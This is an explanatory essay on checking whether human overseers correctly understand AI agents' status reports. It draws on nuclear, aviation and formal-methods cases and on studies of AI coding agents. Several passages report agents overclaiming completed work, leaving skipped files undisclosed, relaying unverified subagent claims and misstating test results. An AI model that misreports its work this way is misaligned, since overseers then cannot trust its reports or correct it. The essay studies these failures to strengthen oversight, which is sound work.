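# Verifying that human overseers correctly understand status reports from AI systems

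## What has to match before a status report is understood

People who supervise an AI system seldom watch every step of its work. They rely on status reports, which are the signals, alerts, summaries and statements a system gives a person about what it is doing, what it has done or what information it has. Examples include "task complete", "waiting for input", "fairly confident" and a green light on a panel. The overseer is the person who relies on such a report to accept, correct or stop the system's work. An overseer reads a report correctly when the belief they form matches the state that the report stands for. The match is hard to confirm because the overseer often has little other information.

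The difficulty has grown with coding agents, which are language models that open and edit files and run programs on their own. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that people increasingly trust these agents to work alone for long periods, but that the final response often leaves it unclear what the agent did. The problem is older than AI, though, and a well-documented case comes from a nuclear power plant.

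### Three Mile Island

The pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened, as it should have. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the power used to open the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and in the first 100 minutes some 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, over a third of the system's capacity.

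The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the indicator light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The light was accurate, since power to the valve was off. But the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and because they relied on it, they did not heed other signs that the valve was still open.

The pipe that drained the valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve. The shift supervisor attributed the heat to the valve having opened earlier and to a valve leak that usually kept the pipe hot. Meanwhile, the water level in the pressurizer was rising, which the operators took as proof that the reactor had plenty of water. But within about six minutes, steam bubbles were forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the pressurizer. The operators,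 afraid of overfilling the system, had already cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. The Commission concluded that if they had left the supply alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

The accident had causes beyond the light and the crew. The Commission attributed much of the fault to poor training, confusing procedures, and a control room that nobody had systematically evaluated for use in a serious accident. More than 100 alarms went off early on, and some key indicators were on the back of the panel. A relief valve had also stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, in September 1977. Operators there interfered with the emergency water supply too, apparently because they relied on the same rising level. Since different operators made the same mistake at both plants, the instruments probably misled them.

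### The chain from state to belief

Four things have to match: the actual state of affairs, such as the position of a valve; the information the system has about that state; the report; and the overseer's belief.

An AI system can base a status report on its record and its internal state. The record is the log of its actions, tool calls (commands to open a file or run a program) and results, and it is separate from anything the system writes about its own work. The internal state is what the system represents inside itself, which the overseer cannot observe directly.

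Suppose a user asks an agent to review 40 source files for security defects. The agent reports "review complete", and the user concludes that the agent has examined all 40 files and that the code is fit to ship. If the user is mistaken, at least one of four things has gone wrong.

The system may be wrong about the state of the work. Suppose the agent listed the files with a command that skips hidden folders, got 37 names and read all 37. It would have no sign that work remained, even though three files in hidden folders were unread. Delegation can produce the same result. The agent hands ten files to a subagent, a second agent working under it. The subagent reads six and reports "all read", and the first agent passes this on. In a document quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A log that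 included the subagent's actions would show that four files were not read. But *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, points out that an entry marked as completed in a log of effects does not show that the workspace ended up as intended.

A report may also depart from the system's own record. For example, an agent may write "I read all 40 files" when the log in front of it shows that it opened 31. This is an overclaim, a report of work that the system's own record shows it did not do. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents that had missed files misled the reader about it in 80.4% of runs. *AgentSWE* describes a subtler case. The model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it handed over differed from every version it had run. Reports can understate results too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash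 reported that two test tasks had stayed at zero in every round, when its own record had one of them at 36 and 22.

A report can also be true but say less than the reader supposes, as with the valve light. Suppose an agent searches all 40 files for a dozen dangerous function calls, inspects the hits and stops. "Review complete" is true of that review, but the user imagines a line-by-line reading. Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched once a single line unique to it has entered the agent's context, the text available to the model. They chose this lenient standard because targeted searching can be a legitimate way to do the job, and they found runs in which an agent touched every file without reading every line. By this standard, "I covered all 40 files" can be true when the agent has seen very little of the code.

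The last possibility is that the overseer understands the report but draws a wrong inference from it. Suppose an agent truthfully writes that it read all 40 files in full and found no serious defect. The user concludes that the code has no serious defect, which does not follow. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in their files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. That ratio implies that the agents with full coverage also missed some. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake. They knew what the pressurizer gauge measured, and the level really was rising, but they wrongly inferred from a full pressurizer that the reactor was full too.

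These last two failures are easy to confuse but need different remedies. A fuller report ("searched for twelve patterns, read 9% of the lines") corrects a user who has imagined the wrong kind of review, but it may not help a user who already understands the report and reasons badly from it.

Omissions are harder to classify. If the agent skipped nine files and wrote only "review complete", it may have departed from its record, or it may have said something true that the user over-reads, depending on how much the word "review" commits it to. Smyth and colleagues sort incomplete runs into three groups. An *admission* discloses the gap, an *omission* leaves it undisclosed, and an *overclaim* explicitly asserts full reading. They count omissions and overclaims together as misleading, which seems right for an overseer's purposes, since the user ends up with the same false belief in both cases.

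A real report can also be wrong in more than one way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to give database tables the same indexes whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete," but in some cases its code exited before checking the indexes. Since its tests had passed, the agent may well have been mistaken about the state of the work, but it also claimed more than two passing tests could support. In another case from the same study, an agent expressed too much certainty. It first hedged, writing that a program "should start normally", and then assured the user that the program would start without hanging, although the test had never exercised the program's actual services.

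A report is faithful if the record supports every claim in it, with the scope and certainty stated. Faithfulness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct belief. A faithful report can still mislead a reader who infers too much from it. An agent that writes "all 40 files" without checking its log may happen to have read all 40, so the user's belief is true by luck. One correct belief is therefore weak evidence that the next report will also produce a correct belief.

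### Three senses of "what the system means"

"What the system means" is ambiguous, and an overseer may understand it in one sense but not in another.

A status report's meaning may be the one a designer fixed for the signal. Suppose the software around the agent prints "complete" whenever the agent's process ends without an error. Then "complete" means that the process ended without an error, whatever happened to the files, and anyone with the code or manual can find this out. The valve light had this kind of meaning.

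It may instead refer to what the record supports. For the agent that skipped nine files, that is "opened 31 of 40", which a reader can work out from the log without the agent's summary.

It may instead refer to what the model's internal state represents. The model may contain the information that nine files remain, contain nothing about them, or represent the review as finished. The log is not enough to determine which, and this uncertainty is the starting point for the argument that a system could have knowledge that no outside check would reveal.

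A status report of "complete" can be correct by the designer's definition but unsupported by the record, while nobody knows what the model represents. Two people who disagree about whether the user understood the report may be using different senses of "complete".

People can check a report in any of the three senses of meaning without first deciding whether AI systems have intentions, even though what a speaker means in ordinary conversation is what the speaker intends to get across. A panel light has no intentions, and its meaning comes from the people who wired it. Checking a report against a log is a comparison of two texts. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a final response that asserts an action, or a level of completion, that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. They point out that this definition "requires no inference about intent". The definition also does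 not depend on whether the work turned out well.

The internal sense does not require attributing intentions to a system, although talk of what the system represents may seem to. In this sense, a state inside a system represents how much fuel is left if the state varies with the amount of fuel and the system's later behaviour depends on that state. The sensor in a car's tank meets both conditions without having intentions. Whether some part of a model keeps track of unread files is likewise a question about information, and a person can investigate it without taking a view on whether the model is trying to deceive anyone.

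If we ignore intention, we can't distinguish a lie from a mistake, which matters to anyone who wants to predict when the fault will recur. The distinction matters much less to a user deciding whether to ship the code, because the nine files are unread either way.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 4(c) requires that such a system be provided to its deployer in a form that enables overseers "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output" (consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). The neighbouring points cover over-reliance on the system, the freedom to override its output and the means to halt it with a stop button. Overseers must interpret the output correctly to use these powers, since an overseer who believes that all is well has no reason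 to stop the system.

As worded, the provision requires that overseers be able to interpret the output, "as appropriate and proportionate", but not that they succeed on any given occasion. It covers only high-risk systems, so it would usually not apply to an agent reviewing code for an ordinary software project.

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities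 must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

There is also no agreed test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough, and predicts that procedures for testing compliance will be complex.

There are five main views about how to confirm that an overseer has read a report correctly. The first is to fix the meaning of every signal in advance and prove that the display lets the overseer tell apart states that call for different actions. The second is that overseers must show what they have understood, for instance by repeating a message so that the sender can catch a misunderstanding. The third, from people who study how readers take words such as "likely", is to choose a report's wording by the belief it actually produces.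 The fourth, from those who audit agents, is to check each claim in a report against the record of the work. Fifth, some alignment researchers hold that none of these checks reveals what the system itself represents, so only a method that reaches its internal state is enough.

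## The case for signals with fixed meanings and displays proved sufficient

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing a system exactly and proving what it can and cannot do. Some researchers apply them to the panels and screens people use to supervise machines. They think designers can settle much of the question of whether overseers will understand a system before anyone relies on it, by proving that its display is sufficient.

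These researchers most want to rule out mode confusion, in which the operator loses track of which mode the automation is in. An autopilot levels off at a chosen altitude in one mode but keeps climbing until someone intervenes in another, so a pilot who misjudges the mode will be wrong about what the aircraft does next. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, trace mode confusion to too little feedback from the interface about the automation's state or to an operator's wrong idea of how the automation works.

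### An autopilot that kept climbing

A pilot reported one such case to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had reached 26,500 when controllers in Memphis cleared the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000. But the autopilot had already entered capture mode, in which it levels the aircraft off at the selected altitude, and the new selection cancelled the capture. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. No warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was by then 28,500 feet.

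Degani and Heymann (2008), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, use this report to illustrate a method for checking displays and manuals. They compared a description of what an autopilot did, based on extensive testing on a flight simulator, with a description of what a pilot would expect it to do, based on the aircraft's manual.

The real autopilot and the manual's version of it differ in what happens when a pilot selects a new altitude during capture. In both, the autopilot goes into one of two modes. In the constrained mode it flies at a set vertical speed towards the target altitude, and in the unconstrained mode it holds the vertical speed with no target. The real autopilot chooses the mode by comparing the new altitude with the altitude at which capture began. In the manual's version, it compares the new altitude with the aircraft's current altitude. Suppose capture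 began at 26,000 feet, the aircraft has climbed to 26,600, and the pilot selects 26,300. That altitude is behind the aircraft, so a pilot following the manual expects the unconstrained mode. But it is ahead of the altitude at which capture began, so the autopilot goes into the constrained mode.

The Memphis incident falls outside this gap because 24,000 feet was below both the aircraft and the altitude where capture began, so both rules predict the unconstrained mode. A crew that remembered and applied the manual's rule would have expected the climb to continue. The comparison exposed a defect in the manual, but correcting it would not have helped a crew that had forgotten the rule or never noticed the mode change.

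### How the proof works

The method needs a model of the machine, a specification of the task, a model of the interface and a user model. The task specification sorts the machine's states into groups that the user must tell apart. The user model is the user's simplified picture of the machine's states and what causes it to change between them. Degani and Heymann assume the machine is deterministic, so the same event in the same state always has the same result.

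The analyst then runs the machine and the user model side by side. Each combined state is a pair (*q*, *p*), where *q* is the machine's actual state and *p* is the state the user believes it is in. An event that the display shows moves both, from (*q*, *p*) to (*q*′, *p*′), but an event that it hides moves only the machine, to (*q*′, *p*). A display may also show several events in the same way, in which case the user model records only that one of them occurred.

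A combined state can be faulty in three ways. It is an *error state* if the user believes the machine is in one group when it is in another. It is a *blocking state* if the machine can make a change that the user model does not include. It is an *augmenting state* if the user model includes a change that the machine cannot make. If no reachable combined state has any of these faults, the display and the manual are correct for the task.

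In Degani and Heymann's example, the machine has five states, numbered 1 to 5, and the user model has three, A to C. The user sees every kind of event except one, labelled μ. If the user model kept track of the machine, each machine state would be paired with a single user state, giving five pairs. The combined model has eleven, because the user may believe the machine is in A, B or C when it is in state 3, and may hold either of two beliefs when it is in any other state. Some of the combined states are error states and others are blocking states. When μ occurs, the machine changes state but the user model does not, so the user interprets every later event from the wrong starting point.

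The reader can follow such a mismatch step by step in an invented coding agent of the same size. The table shows which state the software around the agent enters after each event. A dash means the event cannot happen in that state.

| Current state | Agent asks a question | Agent finishes | User presses stop | User answers | Question times out | User gives a new job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
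| 1. Reading the code | 3 | 5 | 5 | – | – | – |
| 2. Editing as instructed | 3 | 5 | 3 | – | – | – |
| 3. Waiting for an answer | – | – | – | 2 | 4 | – |
| 4. Editing on a default answer | 3 | 5 | 3 | – | – | – |
| 5. Closed | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |

The user needs to know whether the agent is working (A), waiting (B) or closed (C), and the display shows everything except the timeout. In the user model, a question takes the agent from working to waiting, and an answer returns it to working. Finishing or pressing stop closes the job, and a new job puts the agent back to work.

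The agent starts by reading, and the user believes it is working, so the pair is 1A. The agent then asks a question, and the pair becomes 3B. If the user answers, the pair becomes 2A. The user's belief has been correct at each step so far.

Suppose the user has gone to lunch and the question times out. The software moves to state 4 while the user's belief stays at B. The pair 4B is an error state, because the agent is editing files while the user believes it is waiting. It is also a blocking state, because the agent may finish at any moment and the user model includes no such event while the agent is waiting. It is an augmenting state as well, because the user expects to be able to answer a question that is no longer open.

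A second fault has a different cause. If the user presses stop while the agent is editing (2A), the user concludes that the job is closed. But the software moves to state 3 and asks whether to keep the half-finished edits, so the pair is now 3C. If that question also times out, the pair becomes 4C, and the agent is changing files on a job the user believes is over.

Showing the timeout would fix the first fault but not the second, because the stop button has different effects in two states that look the same to the user.

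### Finding the smallest correct display

Heymann and Degani also developed an algorithm that generates a display instead of checking one. *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) places it among methods that shrink a state machine to get the smallest adequate interface.

The algorithm starts from the groups in the task specification and compares every pair of states within a group. If some event would send the two states into different groups, they cannot share an indicator, because the user could not predict what the event will do. Separating one pair may require separating others, so the algorithm repeats the comparison until nothing changes. It then looks for the fewest sets of compatible states that cover the whole machine, such that each event leads from one set into a single other set.

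For the invented agent, the display has to show the timeout, because it takes the agent from waiting to working. Among the working states, pressing stop in state 1 (reading) closes the job, but pressing it in state 2 or 4 leads to a question, so reading needs its own indicator. States 2 and 4 react identically to every event and can share the editing indicator. The smallest correct display therefore has four indicators, for reading, editing, waiting and closed. Three would be enough if the designer changed the machine so that pressing stop always led to a question.

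The result is only as good as the task specification. The algorithm merges "editing as instructed" with "editing on a default answer" because the specification doesn't list the difference as something the user needs to know. Many overseers would want to know that an agent had stopped waiting for them and picked its own answer. If the designer never thought of that, the display will be proved sufficient but still leave overseers misinformed.

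When a system has continuous quantities instead of modes, the designer has to choose which quantities to show. Vinod and colleagues treat this choice as a sensor selection problem. They describe the system by linear equations, d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *x* is the state and *u* the control input, and the display shows a set *S* of measurements of *x*. They define Γ(*S*) as the number of independent quantities that a user can work out from the measurements shown and their rates of change. The display is sufficient for the task if adding the measurements that define the task, *S*<sub>task</sub>, would give the user no new information, which means that Γ(*S*) = Γ(*S* ∪ *S*<sub>task</sub>). The designer looks for the smallest sufficient set.

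Their example is a robot that carries a camera along a line. The task is to keep its speed above a minimum. A display of position alone is sufficient, because the user can get speed from the rate at which position changes. Acceleration alone is insufficient because the user would have to add it up over time from a known starting speed. The camera's heading does not help. Of the 15 possible combinations of position, speed, acceleration and heading, 12 are sufficient.

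Vinod and colleagues also require Γ(*S*) to reach a threshold that rises as the user's trust in the automation falls. They reason that a doubtful user should leave less of the system to the automation. At the highest level of trust, the robot's display needs only one measurement. At the lowest, the user must be able to work out all four quantities, and the smallest display that allows this shows position and heading.

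Vinod and colleagues explicitly assume that a user with adequate awareness of the situation can reconstruct the displayed quantities, their rates of change and combinations of them. They also set aside how the display presents the information. So a screen that shows only position counts as sufficient for monitoring speed because it contains the necessary information, even though a tired operator may not notice that the numbers are changing more slowly.

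### Fixed status words for AI agents

AI agents already use fixed status vocabularies. The Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard Google introduced in 2025, lets agents built by different companies pass work to one another. The client, which may be a program or another agent, sends a task to a remote agent and receives updates on the task's state. The specification defines eight main states. A task can be *submitted* or *working*, or it can be paused as *input-required* or *auth-required* when the remote agent needs information or authorisation to continue. It ends as *completed*, *failed*, *canceled* or *rejected*, and cannot then be restarted.

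The remote agent's side sets these states. A client can ask to cancel a task, but the remote side determines whether the cancellation takes effect. Nothing in the protocol checks "completed" against the work. The protocol deliberately treats the remote agent as opaque so that companies can cooperate without exposing their agents' tools or internal reasoning, and its security features help to establish who sent a message, not whether it is true. The protocol defines "completed" to mean that the remote side has declared the task finished. A client who takes it to mean that the work is done and correct has made the same kind of mistake as the operators who misread the valve light at Three Mile Island.

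The vocabulary is still useful. A client can determine from "input-required" that the task will not continue without a response, without interpreting a paragraph of prose. A developer can also make a word more informative by attaching a stricter condition to it, for instance by letting the software send "completed" only after a set of tests has passed. However, the client has to get information about that condition from another source, because the protocol uses the same word with or without it.

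### How far a proof can reach

Model checking is the usual tool for proofs about displays. A program searches every state a model can reach for a violation of some required property, and if it finds one, it produces a counterexample, a list of the steps that lead to the fault. Bolton and colleagues describe how Campos and Harrison used model checking on the interface of a medical syringe pump to test whether a user could get from each of its 54 states to each of the others. Harrison, Martinie and colleagues discuss three software tools, CIRCUS, PVSio-web and IVY, that support the analysis of safety-critical interfaces.

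An exhaustive search can find a sequence that no tester thought to try, but each new component multiplies the number of combinations to check. This problem, known as state explosion, means that a realistic system can require more memory and time than are available. Bolton and colleagues list several techniques that reduce the problem, but they conclude that model checking still limits the size of system an analyst can evaluate. For systems with continuous variables, the techniques they surveyed could handle no more than about half a dozen such variables. The main alternative is theorem proving, in which an expert guides a program through a proof. It avoids some of these limits but takes a great deal of skilled work and is less likely to reveal problems that the analyst did not anticipate.

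A language model makes the difficulty much worse because it has no short list of modes that an engineer could write down, and its next action depends on everything in its context. Supporters of formal methods can reply that the software around the model does have such a list. Ordinary code decides whether an agent is running, whether it is waiting for permission and whether the stop button has taken effect. Engineers can model that code and prove things about it, and researchers have started to do so. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) lists agentic frameworks among the systems to which others have applied temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen and when.

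The reply works for the controls, because an overseer needs to know whether the agent has stopped and a proof about the surrounding software can settle that. It does not work for most of what an agent reports about its work. "I reviewed all 40 files" describes what the model did, and no state of the surrounding software corresponds to a careful review. The software can count the files the agent opened, and a designer could add that count to the display. But a model that misjudges its own work can still trigger a false "done" message, even when the software functions as specified.

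The user model is another weak point, because a proof holds only if its models of the machine and the person are both accurate. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, argue that the person is considerably harder to model. Engineers design the machine and can describe it, while a person's behaviour depends on psychological and social factors that are hard to describe formally. Degani and Heymann took their user model from a manual, which a pilot may have forgotten. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, add that people can miss or misunderstand a visible signal, especially on a crowded display. The formal model assumes that the user registers every visible event.

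### Whether people can read an exact specification

Someone also has to check that a formal specification matches what people want from the system. Many researchers have claimed that this is easy because each symbol has an exact meaning and translates into ordinary language. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this claim at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in *STL*. They first searched for papers on temporal logic that made the claim, and found 25 published between 2012 and 2022. None included a test of whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the specifications.

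They then recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The participants looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue team had to reach a flag and carry it home without running into stationary red opponents. In each of 30 trials, a participant saw a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team, and judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They could answer that the rules were valid, that they were invalid because no plan could satisfy them, or that they were invalid because they permitted a plan that lost. Participants also rated their confidence, and they earned more money for more correct answers.

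The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which can express limits on measured quantities over stretches of time. Participants saw them as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They received instructions and practice questions with feedback for all three formats.

On average, participants answered 45% of the trials correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The format made no significant difference, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. The length and complexity of the rules also made no significant difference, although all the rules were short. People familiar with formal methods tended to do better, but their scores varied widely.

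Participants did well on valid rules, but when the rules permitted a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to make sure that no permitted plan could lose. Overseers who check a system this way could miss ways it can fail.

Across all participants, confidence was only very slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Those familiar with formal methods were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers had confused having precise semantics with being interpretable to humans.

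Siu and colleagues do not claim that their figures predict how people would perform with real robots. The task was new to all participants, the stakes were low, and participants did not know how often such specifications are valid. The task was also much harder than reading a status light, because it required reasoning about every plan that a set of rules allows. The study is therefore only weak evidence against a small vocabulary such as "working" and "waiting", but it is better evidence against relying on a person to approve the specification behind a proof. The formal approach is most vulnerable at that step, because a proof from the wrong specification gives false assurance.

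Later research has not removed the problem. In *STL*, a follow-up from a group that again included Siu, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. The subtitle, "Still Tricky Logic", suggests that the difficulty remained. According to *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models* (2026), a central challenge is still that people without training in formal methods struggle to judge whether a formula matches the requirement it came from. To address this, the paper proposes short explanations that link each part of a formula to the original wording, and timelines that show the order of events.

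*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a more favourable result from testing ASQ-IT, a tool with an interface for making formal queries about an agent's behaviour. The participants had no training in logic. Most could form suitable queries and understand the output, although some had trouble with parts of the syntax. This result is compatible with the MIT study's because participants in that study had to rule out every possible failure, while ASQ-IT users asked about a particular kind of behaviour.

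*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* goes further and lets the user work without a formula. The user sees short sequences of events and accepts or rejects each one. In its example, the user accepts a pickup followed by a delivery and rejects a pickup and a delivery at the same moment. Both answers fit the rule that every pickup must have a delivery at some later step, but they also fit other rules. The software therefore finds a sequence that this rule allows and another fitting rule forbids, and asks the user about it. Here the sequence is two pickups in a row and then one delivery. The user rejects it, which eliminates the first rule, because that rule lets one delivery count for both pickups.

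## The case for making the overseer show what they have understood

A proof about a display assumes that the overseer notices what the display shows and reasons from it as the manual describes. Some people would rather test this by asking the overseer to repeat a message, write a definition or answer a question, then comparing the response with what the message meant. Pilots and air traffic controllers do this over the radio, and designers of warning signs test their symbols on the public. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed an exam that would extend the idea to AI systems whose explanations a person may struggle to follow.

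### Readback over the radio

A readback is the receiver's repetition of a message to its sender. For example, when an aircraft is about to leave one controller's sector for another's, the controller gives the pilot a new radio frequency by saying "contact Kansas City Center on 125.46". The pilot answers "twenty-five forty-six" and adds the aircraft's call sign to identify who is speaking. The controller compares this with the frequency he gave and corrects any mistake, such as "twenty-five sixty-four". A controller who fails to correct a wrong readback has made a hearback error.

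*Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of recordings in which controllers issued 1,169 clearances and instructions. Pilots made nine readback errors, a rate of 0.77%, and eight of the nine involved a radio frequency. Controllers corrected seven and missed two. A 1993 study of the same kind of traffic found an error rate of 0.76%, and controllers missed 11% of the errors.

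Tower controllers did worse at catching errors. Cardosi (1994), in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined 8,444 messages from ten American towers and found 19 readback errors, of which controllers missed seven (37%). The most common error was confusing the left and right runways of the same number.

Pilots clearly get few instructions wrong, but the rates at which controllers miss those errors are much less certain because they come from so few cases. Seven misses out of 19 errors gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 59%, and two out of nine gives 6% to 55%. Cardosi also cites a study of approach control in which controllers corrected only half of the errors. So a controller may well miss a third or more of the wrong readbacks. The system works because a mistake gets through only if the pilot makes an error and the controller misses it, which happened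 in fewer than one message in 1,000 in the towers. The same check would give much less protection to an overseer who misread one report in five.

Controllers miss errors partly because they are busy with other tasks, and Cardosi gives this as a reason for pilots to ask when in doubt rather than rely on the controller. By 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration was looking into software that could help catch these errors. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) describes the aim as detecting wrong readbacks that controllers leave uncorrected, which are one cause of aircraft entering runways when they should not.

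Long messages are harder to read back. In the earlier study of traffic between airports, messages with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but produced 26% of the readback errors. A coding agent's closing summary can easily contain 20 claims, so a user who tried to read back all of it would probably leave some out.

Readback also cannot catch a message that was wrong from the start, because it checks only whether the listener took the message in correctly. Lennertz and colleagues summarise a review of incident reports from the Kansas City centre, in which 14% of the losses of radio contact happened because a controller gave out the wrong frequency. A pilot can read back a wrong frequency perfectly. In the same way, an agent that opened 31 files and reported 40 would have no reason to correct a user who replied, "So you read all 40."

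### How speakers establish that they are understood

Controllers and pilots follow a strict version of grounding, the process by which speakers and listeners in every conversation establish that they have understood one another. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something, and in the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. Until both phases are complete, the speaker may not have communicated anything.

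A listener can be in one of four states: not noticing that anyone spoke (state 0), noticing but not hearing the words properly (state 1), hearing the words correctly but not understanding them (state 2), or understanding what the speaker meant (state 3). Clark and Brennan quote a Marx Brothers exchange in which Groucho tells Chico, "I want you to meet Mr. Jones," and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico heard every word but misunderstood, so he is in state 2, and Groucho finds this out only because Chico answers.

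A word-for-word repetition proves only that the listener has reached state 2. This is enough for a radio frequency, because a pilot who has the right digits has nothing else to understand. But a user could type back "review complete" without having any idea what kind of review the agent carried out.

Clark and Brennan describe better evidence of understanding, such as an alternative description, where the listener puts the message in different words. In one of their recorded conversations, a speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park" and the listener asks whether he means Joe Wright. A user might similarly ask an agent, "So you searched for a dozen function calls and didn't read the rest?" The user has stated a specific interpretation, which the agent, or software with access to the log, can confirm or correct.

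An overseer's reply can also show what they understood, without their having to stop and confirm it. A user who replies "now read the nine files you skipped" has understood that the agent skipped nine files. This evidence takes no extra work to collect, but it helps only when people who understood the report differently would respond differently. A user might reply "Thanks, merge it" because they know the agent read 31 files and accept the risk, or because they think it read all 40.

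People do not demand the same evidence of understanding in every situation. They try to reach a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", with as little joint effort as they can. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number aloud more than 70% of the time, since a single wrong digit would have made the call useless. When speakers have a lot of exact detail to convey, they break it into short instalments and wait for the listener to repeat each one. The same technique would suit an agent's long summary. The user could confirm their understanding of what the agent read, then what it changed, then what it tested.

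### Why no exchange ends in certainty

A readback is a message too, so the receiver might want to know whether it arrived. The sender could acknowledge the readback, but then the sender might want to know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and so on. Computer scientists have studied this regress as the Two Generals' Problem.

Two generals are camped on separate hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows that the generals can never attack, even if the messenger gets through every time.

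The proof is by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack. If no message arrives, the second general knows nothing of the plan, so the generals cannot attack together. Suppose that *k* delivered messages are never enough, and imagine a plan that works with *k* + 1. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the intended receiver must attack even if the last message is lost. So *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore, no finite number of messages is enough.

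Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of levels of knowledge. *E*φ means that everyone in the group knows φ, *E*²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and *E*<sup>*k*</sup>φ repeats "everyone knows that" *k* times. A fact φ is common knowledge when *E*<sup>*k*</sup>φ holds for every *k*. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, but each delivered message adds at most one level. When the first message arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first does not know that the second knows it. If an acknowledgement arrives, the first general knows this too, but the second does not know whether the acknowledgement got through. *Common knowledge revisited* gives the general theorem that, if delivery is not guaranteed, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without it.

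An overseer's attention is an unreliable channel. A message can reach the screen without the overseer reading it, or the overseer can read it and misunderstand it. So no exchange of confirmations will give a system and its overseer full common knowledge of what a report meant.

The practical reply to the two generals problem is that nobody needs certainty. The generals fail because they accept no risk at all. Suppose a messenger gets lost one time in ten. The first general sends three messengers by separate routes and attacks whatever happens, and the second attacks if at least one of them arrives. If the routes are independent, all three messengers get lost one time in 1,000, so the first general can be 99.9% confident of support. If the second general attacks, he knows the first will too. The theorem still rules out certainty for both generals, but most commanders would accept those odds.

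Halpern and Moses also define weaker kinds of shared knowledge that real systems can reach, including one for actions that need only happen within a bounded time of each other. Clark and Brennan find that conversation avoids an endless chain of acknowledgements more simply. One person reads out a library number, the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says "thanks very much". The thanks shows that the "yes" was heard and moves the conversation on, so nobody has to acknowledge the thanks.

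Most oversight is also easier than the generals' problem because doing nothing is usually safe. Before an agent deletes a folder, the user should know which folder it will delete, and the agent should have evidence that the user knows. One good readback can supply both levels of knowledge. If the readback is lost, the agent waits and the user loses some time.

### What an approval click confirms

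Many coding agents stop before a risky step and ask the user to approve it by clicking a button. The click doesn't show that the user understood the proposal, though designers may think it does. It resembles a pilot's "roger" in reply to a controller's instruction. Cardosi points out that this reply gives the controller no chance to catch an error, because a pilot who has misheard the instruction says "roger" too.

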